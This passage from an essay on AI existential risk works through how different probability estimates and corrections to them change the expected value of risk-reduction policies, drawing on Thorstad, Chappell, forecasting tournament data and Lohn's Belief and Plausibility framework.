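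The choice of scale affects how much priority someone should give to preventing catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that, even for people who care most about the distant future, many other ways of helping have about as much expected value as reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction or permanent ruin). Suppose a reform would make the future 1% better if humanity survives. If the probability of AI catastrophe is 0.01%, the reform is worth about 100 times as much as eliminating that risk. At 1%, the two are worth about the same. At 90%, eliminating the risk is worth 900 times as much as the reform.

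So far *V* has stayed fixed while *p* changed. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that people who think existential risk is high have less reason than they suppose to call its reduction astronomically valuable. His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, gives every century the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then:

*v* × (1 − *r*) / *r*

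The value of the future is the value of one century multiplied by the odds of surviving one. A risk of 20% per century makes the future worth four centuries, and a risk of 0.1% makes it worth nearly a thousand. If the running examples are risks per century, moving from 0.01% to 1% divides the value of the future by 101, while moving from 99% to 90% multiplies it by 11. The odds change by the same factors.

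Suppose a measure removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk *r* but leaves later risks unchanged. It raises the chance of surviving the century by *fr*. Survival is worth *v*/*r*, which is the value of this century, *v*, plus the expected value of later ones, so the measure is worth *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*. The risk cancels out because when it is higher, the measure prevents more of it, but the expected future is shorter. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century's value, whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%.

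The next table repeats the comparison for a risk that is the same every century.

| What the measure does this century | Effect of 0.01% to 1% on its value | Effect of 99% to 90% on its value |
|---|---|---|
| Removes a fixed number of percentage points | divides it by 100 | raises it by 10% |
| Removes a fixed fraction of the risk | none | none |
| Lowers the log-odds by a small fixed amount | cuts it by 1% | multiplies it by 10 |

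For someone who starts at 0.01%, accepting a higher risk now never makes a measure more valuable. In one variation on his assumptions, Thorstad supposes that each century is worth more than the last by a constant amount. Removing a fraction *f* of the risk *r* is then worth *fv*/*r*, where *v* is the value of the present century, so moving from 0.01% to 1% makes the measure a hundredth as valuable. If every century is worth the same, even a measure that cut the risk by 10% in every century forever would be worth only five-ninths of a century at a risk of 20%.

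Thorstad thinks the best escape for those who consider the risk high is the "time of perils" hypothesis, on which the risk stays high for *N* centuries and then becomes very low. The main part of a measure's value is then:

*f* × *r*(1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × (value of a safe future)

If only this century is dangerous, the expected value of a measure that removes a fixed fraction of the risk is proportional to *r*, as it was for the shutdown system. If the next century is equally dangerous, the value is proportional to *r*(1 − *r*), because humanity must also survive that century to benefit from surviving this one. In that case, even a measure that removes a fixed fraction of the risk follows the log-odds pattern.

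In one example from *High risk, low reward*, the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period and 0.01% afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries if the dangerous period lasts two centuries, but only three centuries if it lasts 20, and a tenth of a century if it lasts 50. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. She should spend a lot on staying alive if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, she will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time she has.

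He doubts that the dangerous period will be short, because people who think the risk is high usually blame powerful technology, and future technology will be more powerful still. But he leaves aside the argument that AI itself could end the danger, for example if one competent system managed every other risk. This is a large omission for anyone applying his model to AI.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that AI is a risk of transition. If humanity survives the arrival of superintelligence, or if superintelligence is impossible, the danger may not return every century. As an example of constant risk, the essay takes the 0.1% annual chance of extinction used in the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change. At that rate, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a century but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000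 years, which the essay considers much too pessimistic. It gives a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, the reply was that the figure was a subjective judgment.

The transition model fits most worries about AI better than a constant-risk model does, because people who fear superintelligence mainly fear what happens when someone first builds it. If the man raises his estimate of AI risk from 0.01% to 1% without changing his view of later dangers, a measure that removes half the AI risk becomes 100 times as valuable to him. Thorstad's model still affects *V*, since other catastrophes could end the future that this measure saves.

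Chappell (2025) replies in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* that even a 1% chance that the time of perils hypothesis is true can make the expected stakes high. By Thorstad's own figures, the measure is worth 160 centuries in one case and a tenth of a century in another. If we give the first case a 1% chance and the second 99%, the expected value is 1.7 centuries, which is 17 times the value in the second case alone.

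Thorstad, who wants substantial evidence before granting even a 1% chance, answered on Reflective Altruism that supporters of this reasoning reduce a project's expected value each time they apply it to another claim. If the case for a project depends on three independent claims with a 1% chance each, only a millionth of its apparent value remains. He compares the method to Pascal's wager, the argument for believing in God because the possible reward is infinite. Anyone can invent another god who punishes believers, so we still have to ask how plausible each claim is.

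Chappell made an exception for cases where an equally credible opposing danger cancels the benefit. In his reply to Thorstad, he added that the original paper had called the arguments for the hypothesis "inconclusive", which isn't a reason to treat its probability as negligible. His arithmetic is right, but it shows only that the conclusion depends on whether we should give the hypothesis a probability of 1% or far less.

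One of Chappell's readers argued, much as AGB did, that expecting long survival requires extreme confidence, but then withdrew the point. Suppose the risk is one-half in the second century, one-third in the third, one-quarter in the fourth, and so on. The chance of surviving *N* centuries is then 1/*N*. The expected number of centuries is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, even though no early century is assigned a very low risk.

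### A decision that flips

Suppose a policy halves the risk of AI catastrophe but sacrifices 0.1% of what is at stake. The policy is worthwhile if half the risk is more than 0.1%, so the risk must be above 0.2%. The next table shows the effect of each correction on a starting estimate of 0.01%, at the strength that lowers 99% to 90%.

| Correction | New estimate | Expected benefit per $1 of cost |
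|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | $0.05 |
| Log-odds shift | 0.11% | $0.55 |
| Log-odds scaling towards 50% | 1.2% | $6 |
| Mixing with 50% | 9.2% | $46 |

Someone who uses scaling or mixing should support the policy, but someone who uses the log-odds shift should reject it, even though the shift multiplies their odds by 11. With an anchor of 1% instead of 50%, scaling and mixing raise their probability to only 0.03% and 0.10%, and they should reject the policy whichever rule they use.

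The woman should support this policy whether she puts the risk at 99% or 90%. Her decision would differ only if the policy had an enormous downside. Suppose a permanent ban on advanced AI would halve the risk but sacrifice 90% of the value of the future for those who survive. At 99% risk, the ban raises her chance of survival from 1% to 50.5%. She should support it, because expected value rises from 1% to 5.05% of the future's full value. At 90% risk, the ban raises her chance of survival from 10% to 55%, but expected value falls from 10% to 5.5%, so she should oppose it.

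When only survivors bear the cost, the decision depends directly on the odds. A policy that removes a fraction *f* of the risk and costs survivors a fraction *c* of the future's value is worthwhile when:

*p* / (1 − *p*) > *c* / (*f*(1 − *c*))

The ban is worth supporting only if the odds exceed 18:1, a probability of about 94.7%. If each correction is just strong enough to move the man from 0.01% to 1%, mixing leaves the woman at 98.0%, so she should still support the ban. Scaling lowers her to 90.8% and the log-odds shift lowers her to 49.5%, so in both cases she should oppose it.

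Narayanan and Kapoor write in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that risks of 1% and 0.01% both sound low, and that whether the difference matters depends on how governments use the number. With eight billion people alive, a 1% risk of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, while a 0.01% risk means 800,000. They worry that such calculations could justify halting AI development on the basis of guesses. They also doubt that people interpret the numbers consistently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the risk at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for someone whose estimate was about a thousandth of hers.

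One recommendation is to choose policies that fit a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The policy in the table fails this test because it costs more than it saves when the risk is 0.01%. The test also effectively lets whoever has the lowest estimate decide for everyone. Few governments would insure public buildings if they had to show that the insurance would be worth buying even without any fires. One reader asked whether policies should also have to do more good than harm if the risk is high.

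### Should we ignore very small chances?

Some philosophers and mathematicians think we should ignore sufficiently small probabilities, however much is at stake. Otherwise, a one-in-a-trillion chance of some vast reward could determine everything we do. Reflective Altruism gives three proposed thresholds: around one in 100,000 (the Marquis de Condorcet), around one in a million (Émile Borel), and 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ (Bradley Monton).

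The man's estimate of 0.01% is above all three thresholds, but most safety measures wouldn't eliminate the whole risk. If a measure removes 1% of it, the chance that it prevents a catastrophe is one in a million, which Condorcet would ignore. If the log-odds shift then raises the man's estimate to 0.11%, that chance rises to about one in 90,000, just above Condorcet's threshold. This modest correction would take the measure from having no value to having its full expected value.

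Very pessimistic people have the same problem. For someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe, raising humanity's odds of survival by 1% also has only about a one-in-a-million chance of preventing catastrophe. A rule against acting on tiny probabilities therefore gives people at both extremes a reason to do nothing, and moderating their estimates can remove that reason.

Whether a probability is small enough to ignore also depends on how we divide up the work. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill suggest that $1 billion of careful spending would have at least a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe. If a million people gave $1,000 each, every donor's share of that chance would be one in 100 billion. Borel would let each donor ignore that share, even though the donors' combined chance meets Condorcet's higher threshold. Greaves and MacAskill apply their argument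 to society as a whole. They also point out that nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a seat belt, though driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death.

Thorstad agrees that ordinary uncertainty about AI may not bring the chance of success below Monton's threshold. But he thinks the chance could fall that low once we also multiply by the probabilities that several bold claims about the future and several disputed claims about ethics are true. This applies to arguments that rely on vast future populations. If the risk is 1%, someone who wants to protect people alive today can support the policy in the table without most of those claims.

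### Where forecasters would spend the money

People with low estimates of AI risk don't always treat it as a low priority. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were asked at the start and again at the end how they would divide three resources among existential risks. The resources were an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world where nobody had yet spent anything on these risks. Both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share on every question, except that superforecasters gave more of the $50 billion to nuclear risk in the final survey.

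The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 0.38%, about ten times their estimate for extinction caused by nuclear war. For catastrophes, including those short of extinction, they put AI at 2.13% and nuclear weapons at 4%. They may also have thought that AI safety was underfunded, which would explain why AI came first for the extra $10,000 but not for the $50 billion.

These answers show that someone can estimate a risk at well below 1% and still consider it the best place for the next dollar. But the superforecasters had to divide a fixed budget, so their answers don't show that they wanted to spend more on existential risk overall, or even that they considered such spending worthwhile.

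A funder dividing a budget among several risks can also apply the same correction to each. Suppose a forecaster gives AI extinction 0.38% and nuclear extinction 0.038%, and each correction method is set to the strength that would move 99% to 90%. A log-odds shift gives 4.0% and 0.42%, so AI extinction remains nearly ten times as likely. Scaling the log-odds towards 50% gives about 6.5% and 2.3%, which reduces the ratio to about three. Mixing with 50% gives 9.5% and 9.2%. If spending followed the probabilities, mixing would divide the money almost equally between any two very unlikely disasters, regardless of what the forecaster knew about them. This is a good reason not to use the same fallback probability for every risk.

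### Deciding without a probability

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) suggests that policymakers shouldn't rely on a single probability. Lohn thinks uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance rather than randomness, and he explains the difference with a die. Suppose you have seen three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. You might put the probability of rolling a star at one-third, because one of the three sides you saw has one. But anywhere from one to four of the six sides could have a star.

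Lohn calls the one-in-six figure "Belief", which measures the evidence for an outcome, and the four-in-six figure "Plausibility", which is 100% minus the evidence against it. The difference between them is ignorance. He would have experts divide 100% among certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The same 25% probability could mean 25% certainty that it will happen, 75% certainty that it won't and no ignorance, or 0.1%, 0.3% and 99.6% respectively. Plausibility is 25% in the first case and 99.7% in the second.

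A stated probability can conceal this difference, which can greatly change a group's conclusion. In another of Lohn's examples, two independent experts assign 15% and 20% to catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% reflect ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and their Plausibility is 100%. If the remainder instead reflects confidence that there will be no catastrophe, one standard way of combining their views gives 4.2% for both. Lohn acknowledges that different methods of combining evidence can give strange and varied results. He wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for and against catastrophe.

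These questions are useful, but their answers don't determine what a government should do. Lohn suggests that large Plausibility figures could motivate more aggressive policies. But if we acted on Plausibility alone, we would have to take costly precautions against nearly every danger we didn't understand. We would also have to guard against harm from the precautions themselves, since a ban on AI could plausibly cause a disaster too.

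If the mixing rule weights the fallback by the person's ignorance, a fallback of 0% gives Belief and a fallback of 100% gives Plausibility. For the man at 0.01% with a 2% doubt about his argument, Belief is about 0.01% and Plausibility is about 2%. The policy is worthwhile only above 0.2%, and his range falls on both sides of that threshold. To decide, he has to say whether his fallback is above about 9.5%, which is the judgment he hoped to avoid by not giving a probability. The woman at 99%, with a doubt of 18.4%, has a range from 81% to 99%, so she can support the policy without choosing a fallback.
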